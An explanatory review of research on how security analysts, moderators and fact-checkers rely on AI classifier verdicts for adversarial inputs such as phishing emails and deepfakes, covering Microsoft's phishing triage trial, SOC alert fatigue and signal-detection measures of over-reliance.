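# How human reviewers calibrate trust in AI verdicts on adversarially produced inputs

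## What does it mean to trust an AI verdict the right amount?

Many organisations run an AI classifier over the material they receive and leave the final decision to a person. Security teams do this with emails and files, online platforms with posts, and hospitals with scans. The AI's verdict is its classification, such as "malicious" or "harmless", together with any confidence score or explanation it shows. The reviewer is the analyst, moderator or clinician who sees both the item and the verdict and decides. Some items come from people who want the AI, the reviewer or both to misjudge them. The AI can be confident and wrong about these adversarially produced inputs, and the reviewer may be the only person in a position to catch the error.

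*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that sorts the emails employees report as possible phishing. These reports go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's security alerts. One reported email imitates a notification from DocuSign, the electronic-signature service. The AI classifies it as malicious, explaining that the link redirects to an illegitimate domain and the message tries to hurry the recipient. In Bono's experiment, the analyst could open a screenshot, the list of links and a cleaned copy of any attachment before choosing "malicious" or "not malicious". The AI classified another email, a marketing newsletter, as non-malicious on the grounds that the sender's domain, the branding and the unsubscribe option fitted a professional newsletter, although the sender had never written before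 and the domain had no known reputation. An attacker can also supply branding and an unsubscribe link, so the analyst has to decide how much weight to give that reason.

### Trust and reliance

People struggled to supervise machines that are usually right long before AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks, where engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator's skills fade without practice, yet handling a fault takes more skill than normal operation. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge also argued that when a computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

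In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways this arrangement fails. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly caused by repeated false alarms. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

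Lee and See also separated trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the reviewer accepts, checks or overrules the verdict. An analyst with a long queue may accept verdicts from a system she distrusts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice, 20 of which also collected subjective ratings such as trust or confidence. It concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately. A survey in which analysts report healthy scepticism is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a wrong verdict.

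Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. More trust than that is overtrust, and less is distrust. Lee and See added two requirements. Trust needs resolution, meaning that a large difference in the system's capability should produce a large difference in trust. It also needs specificity, meaning that trust should follow the particular function and situation, not the system as a whole. Bono gave analysts a little specificity by telling them that about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. But the 95% could still be an average of near-perfect results on newsletters and poor results on fake DocuSign notices, and an analyst who applied it to both would trust the AI too much on the DocuSign notices.

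In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) doubt that calibration is a sound goal in general. They argue that it requires a correct answer to compare the AI's with and a stable reference point for the AI's trustworthiness, and that many real decisions offer neither. Phishing review usually has a correct answer, since an investigator can establish whether a link steals passwords. The reference point is less stable, because attackers change their methods and the AI's accuracy last month may not hold for this month's emails.

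### Measuring reliance

Each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate overruling |

Two rates summarise the table. One is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer accepts, which should be high. The other is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepts, which should be low. Overall agreement with the AI gives neither of them. Suppose three reviewers each see 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

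| Reviewer | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Agreement with AI | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

Reviewers A, B, and C agree with the AI equally often, but A makes no mistakes, B accepts right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, and C overrules the AI only when it is right. Final accuracy distinguishes the three, but it can also mislead. A reviewer who accepted all 100 verdicts without reading anything would make 80 correct decisions, more than B or C, but would catch no errors.

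In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants without explanations followed the AI's advice on 69.9% of trials when it was correct, and correctly overrode it on 40.0% of trials when it was wrong. Most of the AI's errors therefore led to a wrong final answer, which the first figure alone would not show.

There is a complication in the "AI is wrong, reviewer accepts" cell. Strictly, over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict that the reviewer could have caught, and some wrong verdicts would have fooled the reviewer anyway. Most experiments deal with this through judge-first review, in which the person records a judgment before seeing the verdict. Researchers can then calculate two narrower measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

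- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how people respond when an AI disagrees with them, using ten datasets that included skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and judgments of news headlines. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases when it was right, and kept their own in 80% of cases when it was wrong. Under-reliance was therefore the bigger problem in these data. However, asking people for a judgment before they see the AI's verdict may itself encourage them to stand by it, and many workplaces show the verdict at once. These measures also leave out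 every case in which the person and the AI both start out wrong, including attacks that deceive both.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated verdict over contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, gives a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that divides it into two forms. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst passes a phishing email because the AI found nothing. Most attackers hope for this kind of error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong directive or alert, as when an analyst blocks a genuine invoice because the AI flagged it.

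*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment with prescribing software. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions, a simple task with interruptions.

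Algorithm aversion, by contrast, leads people to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, often after they see the algorithm make a mistake. This effect does not appear consistently in experiments, and in some of them people prefer the algorithm's advice. People may also under-rely on an algorithm simply because they are confident in their own first answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort finding is more useful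 for designing a review queue, because an organisation can change how many clicks a correction takes more easily than it can change reviewers' attitudes. The report also notes that researchers have little access to data on real use and few long-term studies.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Whether a given verdict deserves acceptance depends on the AI's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of incoming items that are harmful. In Bono's random sample of emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of 93 were malicious, or about 12%. The table uses a round 10% and a hypothetical AI that flags 80% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones.

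| 1,000 items | AI flags as harmful | AI passes as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the AI flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is higher at 93.5%, but an AI that flagged nothing would reach 90% with a recall of zero.

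If the base rate falls to 2% and the AI stays the same, it flags 16 of 20 harmful items and 49 of 980 harmless ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops to 16 of 65, or about 25%, so a reviewer who used to find that most alarms were correct now finds that three out of four are false. Parasuraman and Riley described this route to disuse, in which designers set an alarm without considering the base rate and people stop heeding it. Meanwhile, the share of "harmless" verdicts that are correct rises from 97.7% to 99.6%, although the AI still misses one harmful item in five. A reviewer who learns only from experience will learn to accept "harmless" verdicts, even without the effect that rarity has on attention.

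### Telling items apart and shifting the threshold

A reviewer who starts catching more attacks may have become better at telling attacks from harmless items. Or she may only have become quicker to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations with two numbers, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate as follows:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

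H, the hit rate, is the share of harmful items on which the reviewer raises the alarm, and F, the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless items on which she does. Z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells harmful items from harmless ones, and zero means she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she requires before raising the alarm. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means she raises it readily.

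A reviewer with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of zero. After a warning from management, her hits rise to 85% and her false alarms to 50%. Her d′ is still about 1.0, but her c has moved to about −0.5, so she has become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. If her false alarms had instead fallen to 15% as her hits rose to 85%, her d′ would have doubled to about 2.1 and her c would have stayed at zero.

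Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations can shift people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. They asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and gave some participants recommendations that were right 70% of the time. People who saw a plain recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working without AI. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between conditions, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the shift. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not protect them against the shift. These were lay participants doing 20 short puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a SOC.

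The same reasoning applies to accepting verdicts, with a correct verdict as the signal and acceptance as the response. A warning such as "the AI makes mistakes" may just lower acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts. Berger and colleagues built a model of this kind and concluded that people discriminate too poorly between correct and incorrect advice and also use too little of it. The formula gives a d′ of only about 0.4 for their pooled acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice.

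A reviewer still has good reason to shift her threshold somewhat in response to the AI's verdict. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best reviewer uses a lower threshold when the system raises an alert and a higher one when it does not. In the table of 1,000 items, the odds that an item is harmless are 9 to 1 before any verdict, 45 to 80 after a flag, and 855 to 20, or about 43 to 1, after a "harmless" verdict. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should raise the alarm whenever her own evidence favours "harmful" by more than a tenth of those odds. Her threshold is then 0.9 to 1 without the AI and about 4.3 to 1 after a "harmless" verdict, so she needs evidence nearly five times as strong to contradict that verdict as she would need without the AI. The calculation holds only if the AI's usual error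 rates apply to this item and the AI and the reviewer do not tend to make mistakes on the same items.

An input made to deceive can break both conditions because its maker chose its features for their effect on the AI, the reviewer or both. A "harmless" verdict may then be a result of the attack rather than evidence that there was no attack. A reviewer who trusts the AI according to its average record can therefore trust it far too much on that input, especially if the attack was tailored to the particular AI in use.

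## What do security analysts do when the AI calls an attack harmless?

Analysts miss far more attacks when they can see that an AI has called them harmless. Bono measured this in a trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent by planting wrong verdicts in professional analysts' queues. He concluded that people should not review the emails the agent clears. His measurement is the most direct evidence on the question, but whether his conclusion holds depends on how much harm a missed attack does and on how attackers behave.

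### The Microsoft trial

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to classify. They came from the sample of 93 reported emails, 11 of which expert graders had judged malicious. Each analyst joined one of three groups at random:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The verdict group (56) saw the AI's verdict with each email and could open a file containing its reasons. The five emails the AI had flagged came first, followed by the 20 it had cleared.
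- The order-only group (59) saw the emails in that same order but did not know that an AI had arranged them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study. To make a false negative, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and replaced the explanation with one that fitted a harmless email. For instance, he gave a phishing email imitating Microsoft 365 the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also checked that nothing in the new explanation obviously contradicted the email. Each queue contained one false negative and one false positive made this way, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. The accuracy figures that the verdict group read beforehand, 80% for "malicious" and 95% for "not malicious", were therefore exactly right for their queues.

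| What the analyst did | Verdict group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an attack the AI had called harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Passed a harmless email the AI had called harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Flagged a harmless email the AI had called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Flagged an attack the AI had called malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |

The control group caught 83% of the attacks in the first row, so analysts could catch most of them. The 29-point gap is therefore a fair but imprecise measure of over-reliance. Each analyst saw only one planted false negative, which roughly 26 of 56 people missed in the verdict group and 9 of 52 missed in the control group, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since the verdict group saw every cleared email after the flagged ones. The order-only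 group could have settled this, but Bono gives these rates only for the other two groups.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. The verdict group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group, and Bono takes both findings as evidence that analysts were not accepting the agent's alarms without checking them. Analysts may look for the reason behind a "malicious" verdict but feel free to move on after a "harmless" one. But the trial was too small to show that false alarms have no influence. With these group sizes, the 6-point difference is compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise.

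### A higher threshold

The verdict group missed more attacks than the control group but also raised fewer false alarms, a pattern that signal detection theory attributes to a shift in threshold. On the emails the agent had cleared, the verdict group flagged 54% of attacks and 14% of harmless messages, while the control group flagged 83% and 35%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2 with the verdict and 1.3 without it, while the criterion (c) was about 0.5 with the verdict and −0.3 without it. These rough figures, calculated from group averages, suggest that analysts who saw the verdict could still tell attacks from harmless mail about as well, but wanted much more evidence before contradicting the AI.

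The trial's scoring rewarded this caution by giving analysts four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. But only one of the 20 cleared emails was an attack, so accepting all 20 "not malicious" verdicts unread would have earned 19 points, compared with about 18.5 at the verdict group's average rates and about 15.7 at the control group's. Accepting the verdicts unread was also the fastest method, and pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, with $85 for the top tenth and $35 for most of the rest.

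So some of the over-reliance was a reasonable response to the incentives. But in a real SOC, a missed phishing email can cost far more than four times what a false alarm does.

### Should anyone review what the agent clears?

Bono recommends a procedure he calls "resolve-benign", in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Microsoft's product already worked this way at the time of the trial. In the trial, he had analysts review every email, then calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the flagged ones.

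Bono favors resolve-benign, in which analysts skip the emails the agent has cleared, mainly because it saves time. When 12% of emails were malicious, as in the original sample, and the agent made no errors, resolve-benign let analysts find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. When 20% were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall, they found 3.1 times as many. Skipping the cleared emails accounted for about four fifths of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest. Bono adds that reviewing cleared emails offers little protection "because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway".

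The cost of the policy is easier to judge in absolute numbers. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 0.8. It flags 118 emails, 94 of them malicious, and clears the other 882, of which 24 are malicious. The organisation can treat those 882 in three ways:

| Treatment of the 882 cleared emails | Attacks caught (of 24) | False alarms | Analyst time |
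|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Review with the verdict shown | about 13 | about 120 | about 26 hours |
| Review at the control group's rates | about 20 | about 300 | about 35 hours |

The figures of 26 and 35 hours depend on correcting a labeling mistake in Bono's table of times. The table is labeled in seconds per email, and it lists the verdict group's times as 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus". Five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50, so 50.5 must be the time for a whole queue. The control group's times add up similarly, to 57.5 against a stated 56.9. The unit must be minutes, because nobody could open and judge 25 emails in 50 seconds. The difference between the two groups' times on harmless emails was not statistically significant, so the gap between 26 and 35 hours is uncertain.

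Bono has a good argument on these numbers. Analysts working through the 118 flagged emails would find about 83 attacks in roughly five hours, or one every four minutes. Among the cleared emails, they would need about two hours to find each attack, with or without the verdict. Unaided review would also produce 300 false alarms, each of which means blocking or investigating a legitimate message. It would catch about seven more attacks than review with the verdict shown, but raise 180 more false alarms. A SOC with a long list of other alerts could reasonably decide to use the time elsewhere.

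The claim that review adds little protection is weaker. Analysts agreed with the agent so often because they could see its verdict, and people who could not see it caught most of the same attacks. This finding supports hiding the verdict on cleared emails as much as it supports abolishing the review. The main accuracy gain Bono reports, a 77% rise in a score that combines precision and recall, also assumes an agent that makes no errors, so closing the emails it clears cannot miss an attack. With the agent at 80% accuracy, analysts under resolve-benign caught 70% of attacks on average, against 79% for the control group. Bono describes this as no loss of protection because the difference was not significant and shrank to 4 points after adjusting for experience, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss.

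The case for review is stronger against a tailored attack. If an attacker finds a wording the agent always clears and sends 20 emails that use it, no analyst sees any of them under resolve-benign. If analysts reviewed all 20, they would catch about 11 with the verdict shown and about 17 without it, at the trial's rates. Catching one could be enough, because the analyst can then search for the others. The count of attacks per hour therefore understates the value of reviewing even a small sample of cleared emails.

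These estimates all apply the trial's catch rates to different conditions. In the trial, one in five emails was malicious, as was one in 20 of the emails the agent cleared. In the worked example, about one in 37 cleared emails is malicious, and in many organisations the share will be lower still. People who rarely find what they are looking for tend to miss a larger share of it, so both groups would probably catch fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms than the table shows.

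The planted errors may also differ from real ones. The agent had originally classified these attacks correctly, whereas an attack that does fool it may be disguised well enough to fool an analyst too. In that case, the control group's 83% is too high. On the other hand, the explanation for a real error might contain a detail that conflicts with the email, and Bono made sure that his explanations did not.

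Finally, Bono works for the company that sells the agent. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 publications in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, and they advise caution about an earlier Microsoft trial of a security assistant because the vendor was evaluating its own product. The same caution applies here. Bono did publish the unflattering 46%, although he uses it to support how the product already works.

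### Definite answers

The agent in the Microsoft trial stated its verdicts flatly. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined whether such wording affects how people respond. They asked 58 people, none of them professional security analysts, to classify emails or records of network traffic, half of them alone and half with a chatbot's help. The 34 who judged emails used Llama 2 and the 24 who judged traffic used GPT-4, both far weaker than current models.

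About half of the chatbot's answers about emails were definite, such as "This is a phishing email", and the rest were more tentative. The odds that people followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the wording was definite (β = 1.57, p = 0.026). Tariq and colleagues report that people tended to accept confident answers even when the answers were wrong, and sometimes ignored cautious answers that were right. If a model's tone does not track its accuracy, reviewers who use tone to decide what to check will check the wrong items.

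Still, the chatbot helped more often than it harmed. Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong judgment to match the AI in 28 cases and gave up a correct one in 8. In another 14, they kept a wrong answer even though the AI was right. The researchers do not report how often participants kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so these counts do not yield a rate of over-reliance.

The results for network traffic are more encouraging about missed attacks. GPT-4 alone detected only half of the intrusions and participants alone detected 59%, but together they detected 75%. Participants evidently did not simply accept GPT-4's verdicts that traffic was normal. One reason may be that 31% of its answers in this task were inconclusive, which left the decision to the participant. However, each participant judged only two traffic samples with GPT-4, so a few different decisions would change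 the percentages noticeably.

### Analysts at work

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting commands and other technical data or polishing their writing, usually in exchanges of one to three turns. They seldom asked it to decide whether something was an attack. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, the agency's own summary of the work, they preferred evidence and context for making their own decisions.

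This is only partly reassuring. The analysts had volunteered to try the tool, had to open a separate page to use it and could not enter confidential data. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, which limited how well it could judge an alert. Singh and colleagues analysed what people asked, but did not measure whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on a wrong one. An explanation can also have the same effect as a verdict. If a chatbot describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert without asking whether it was an attack.

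Newer systems investigate the alert themselves. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built one in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. Their AI "companion" searches the SOC's logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report with a verdict, and the analyst then edits the report and closes the ticket. The researchers compared the drafts with the final reports for 108 live tickets from the spring and summer of 2026. Their figures imply these outcomes:

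| AI's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| **Uncertain** (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| **Malicious** (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed a third of the AI's verdicts, nearly always towards "benign", and never overturned a "benign" one. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much. They point out that analysts distrusted the reports until the companion began to attach screenshots of its sources, that they rewrote verdicts they disagreed with, and that one analyst caught an indicator the AI had invented by asking where it came from. But analysts changed only verdicts where the AI had raised an alarm or hedged, so the table doesn't show that they would catch an attack the AI had called benign.

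This does not prove over-reliance either. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, and all 38 "benign" verdicts may have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets and chose which ones to give to the companion. Towards the end of the study, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Finding out whether they would have noticed a wrong "benign" verdict would have required planting one, as Bono did.

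Practitioners now worry more about missed attacks than false alarms. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to test them. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance on AI highest of five risks, ahead of invented facts and data leaks. The head of security at a large company said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

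A SOC manager expected human review to lapse gradually. People find that a language model works in everyday life, so they start using it for security tasks. It works there too, and one day they skip the review because that is easier. They keep skipping it until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to hand over. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify the output. They and others blamed time pressure, fatigue, explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision. Many also brought up prompt injection, which was not on the researchers' list.

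Such interviews record what people believe. The researchers supplied the list of five risks, and their definition of over-reliance already mentioned reduced oversight, which may have raised that risk's rating. Participants thought that analysts with little expertise were the most likely to trust the AI, but in the Microsoft trial, analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 percentage points higher than other analysts. Bono suggests this is because juniors spend more of their day on reported emails. Practice at the task may protect an analyst better than seniority does.

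### What false alarms teach

Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to a person. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a missed attack may lose the company its data. But security operations centers have long used tools that err in this direction, and the result is alert fatigue, in which analysts who get too many worthless alerts leave some uninvestigated and judge the others less well.

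Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The title comes from a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to a true attack. At that rate, an analyst who closed 100 alerts a day without reading them would dismiss a real one about once every 100 working days.

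Many of these alarms are technically correct. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool detected exactly what it should but the activity was legitimate. One customer of a monitoring service sold what the service's analyst took to be a folding side table. The product's name contained "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would trigger it too. After enough sales, they have good reason to dismiss the alarm on sight, which would make it easier for an intruder who used that command to go unnoticed.

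In a similar case at the university SOC, analysts closed as benign 26 tickets that the companion had called uncertain. Fifteen of them concerned connections through a tunnelling service that students often use for their own projects. Banstola and colleagues attribute these closures to local knowledge that the AI lacked, and they are probably right about most of the tickets. But the same knowledge would make it easy for analysts to dismiss a ticket about an intruder who used the service.

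In 2013, attackers installed malware on the retailer Target's network to steal customers' card data. Target had bought a detection system for $1.6 million months earlier, and it detected the malware. A security operations centre (SOC) in Bangalore picked up the alarm and passed it to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also turned off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that many SOCs avoid automatic responses because false alarms have led them to distrust the tools.

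Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a constant stream of poor alerts start to write rules that suppress whole categories, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity score the tool assigns. An AI that clears alerts fits easily into this routine, because its verdicts match what years of work have taught analysts to expect and it spares them a tedious job. Tired analysts are a poor safeguard, which is an argument for letting the AI close alerts, but they are also unlikely to object when it closes the wrong one.

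### Learning how reliable an aid is

Analysts could respond better if they knew how often the AI is wrong, and experiments with phishing aids suggest that reliability influences how people use them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a laboratory study by Nguyen and colleagues in which 438 students used a warning system based on other users' reports. The experimenters varied the number of reports, who had made them, how accurate the warnings were and whether participants learned the accuracy rate, which had the largest effect. When it was higher, people followed the warnings more, caught more phishing and raised fewer false alarms. In another study in the review, people with well-calibrated trust in a phishing-website detector relied on it more, and those who relied on it more were better at avoiding the sites.

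*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between being told how reliable an aid is and learning it through use. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* describes an experiment that varied both, by telling some participants how reliable the aid was and giving some of them feedback on their choices. The experiment also separated aids that raised false alarms from aids that missed attacks. Research in this area suggests that a stated reliability figure does not always change what people do, and that experience with feedback has a more direct effect.

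The analysts in the Microsoft trial were given an accurate figure for the AI's reliability, and 46% of them still missed the planted attack. In ordinary SOC work, analysts have to judge the AI's reliability from experience, and the feedback they get is uneven. An analyst who investigates a false alarm usually discovers within minutes that the AI was wrong. If she accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict, she may hear nothing for months, or a different team may learn of the mistake. She can therefore become a good judge of the AI's false positives while knowing almost nothing about its false negatives.

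## What happens when moderators and fact-checkers see an AI verdict first?

People who judge online content respond to AI verdicts much as the phishing analysts did. Correct verdicts improve their decisions, but a confident "real" verdict on a fake leads many of them to drop a correct suspicion. On Wikipedia, where volunteers work with AI flags every day, editors undo edits that score just below the threshold for a flag far less often than very similar edits just above it. Most of the controlled experiments used members of the public, though, and researchers have published little about the employees who moderate large platforms.

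### How a moderation queue works

Large platforms receive more posts than people can read, so software checks them first and removes the clearest cases by itself. PhotoDNA recognises copies of known child abuse images, and Wikipedia's ClueBot NG deletes obvious vandalism. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) explains that full automation is too unreliable for most other cases. Posts that merely look suspicious go into a queue for human review, along with posts that users have reported. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tests letting moderators choose in advance which kinds of post the AI may handle alone.

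The moderator typically sees the post, some information about its author and a flag or score from the AI. She can leave the post up, remove it or penalise the account. According to *MoMoE* (2025), paid moderators and unpaid volunteers still do most of this work manually. The paid ones may be the platform's own staff, contractors or people hired through online labour markets (Dang, Riedl and Lease, *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, 2018). Employers commonly set targets for speed and accuracy, so a moderator may have less than a minute for each item.

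Users can usually appeal a removal, and some laws require platforms to let them. But appeals mostly reveal false positives, because someone whose fake passed review has good reason not to report it.

Many people who post harmful material know that software will check it. In pro-eating-disorder communities on Instagram, users wrote "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap", which a filter looking for the usual tag would miss. Someone who wants to repost a banned video can crop, mirror or re-cut it until it no longer matches the stored copy. Generative AI also lets people fabricate evidence. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites reports of customers who allegedly sent retailers AI-altered photos of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The platforms and service centres involved said they could not tell whether AI had made the images.

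Newsrooms also use a classifier to pick out suspicious material, which fact-checkers then review, according to *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content* (2025). *FAccT-Checked* (2026) lists some of the tools, including a browser extension from the news agency AFP for examining suspect media and software from the charity Full Fact that finds claims worth checking. Fact-checkers also look at who posted the item first, what its metadata shows and whether independent sources agree, according to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026). A forger cannot control this evidence just by improving the picture, but a moderator with a full queue seldom has time to gather it.

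### Deepfake video with a detector's help

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; published in *PNAS* in 2022) tested how people use a deepfake detector. The study had 304 paid participants and another 9,188 who found the experiment's website on their own. Participants watched ten-second clips of unknown actors, knowing that half were fake, and rated how confident they were that each clip was a deepfake. They then saw the probability calculated by the detector that had won a contest with $1 million in prizes, and could change their answer.

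| Who judged the 50 clips | Correct |
|---|---|
| Paid participants alone | 66% |
| Paid participants after seeing the detector's output | 73% |
| Detector alone | 80% |

The detector made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. Its advantage was almost entirely in catching fakes. It identified 84% of them, while unaided participants identified 57%. The detector did better on the 50 clips that participants saw than on a larger set of 4,000, where it scored 65%. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) compares that 65% with the 73% that participants scored with the detector's help, and concludes that people and machines do best together. Groh and colleagues did find one combination that beat the detector, the average answer of many people who had seen its output, but few platforms could afford to have a crowd review every clip.

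The detector classified 40 of the 50 clips correctly, and on these its output raised participants' accuracy by an average of 10.4 points. On the other ten, where it was wrong or undecided, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points. The drop was much larger when the detector was confidently wrong.

The detector misled participants on two extra clips of political leaders. It gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and one of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance. After participants saw these figures, the share who recognised the Kim clip as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognised the Putin clip fell from 70% to 55%. So at least 39% of the people who had caught the Kim fake, and 21% of those who had caught the Putin one, gave up a correct answer. They could have drawn on useful evidence of their own, such as whether the leader speaks English or would ever say such a thing.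 Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because it was trained on face swaps, while these clips used synthetic lip movements. An attacker who knows what a detector was trained to recognise can choose another technique.

Poor picture quality is another easy way to make the task harder. The paid participants' average answer was right on 8 of the 14 clips that were grainy, blurry or dark, and on 29 of the other 36. Accuracy fell most, by 18 points, on a very blurry deepfake that the detector gave a 28% chance of being fake.

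With each clip, the paid participants also became 0.9% more likely to call the next one fake, so by the end they caught more deepfakes but rejected more real videos. Their overall accuracy did not change, which suggests they had lowered their threshold for calling a clip fake.

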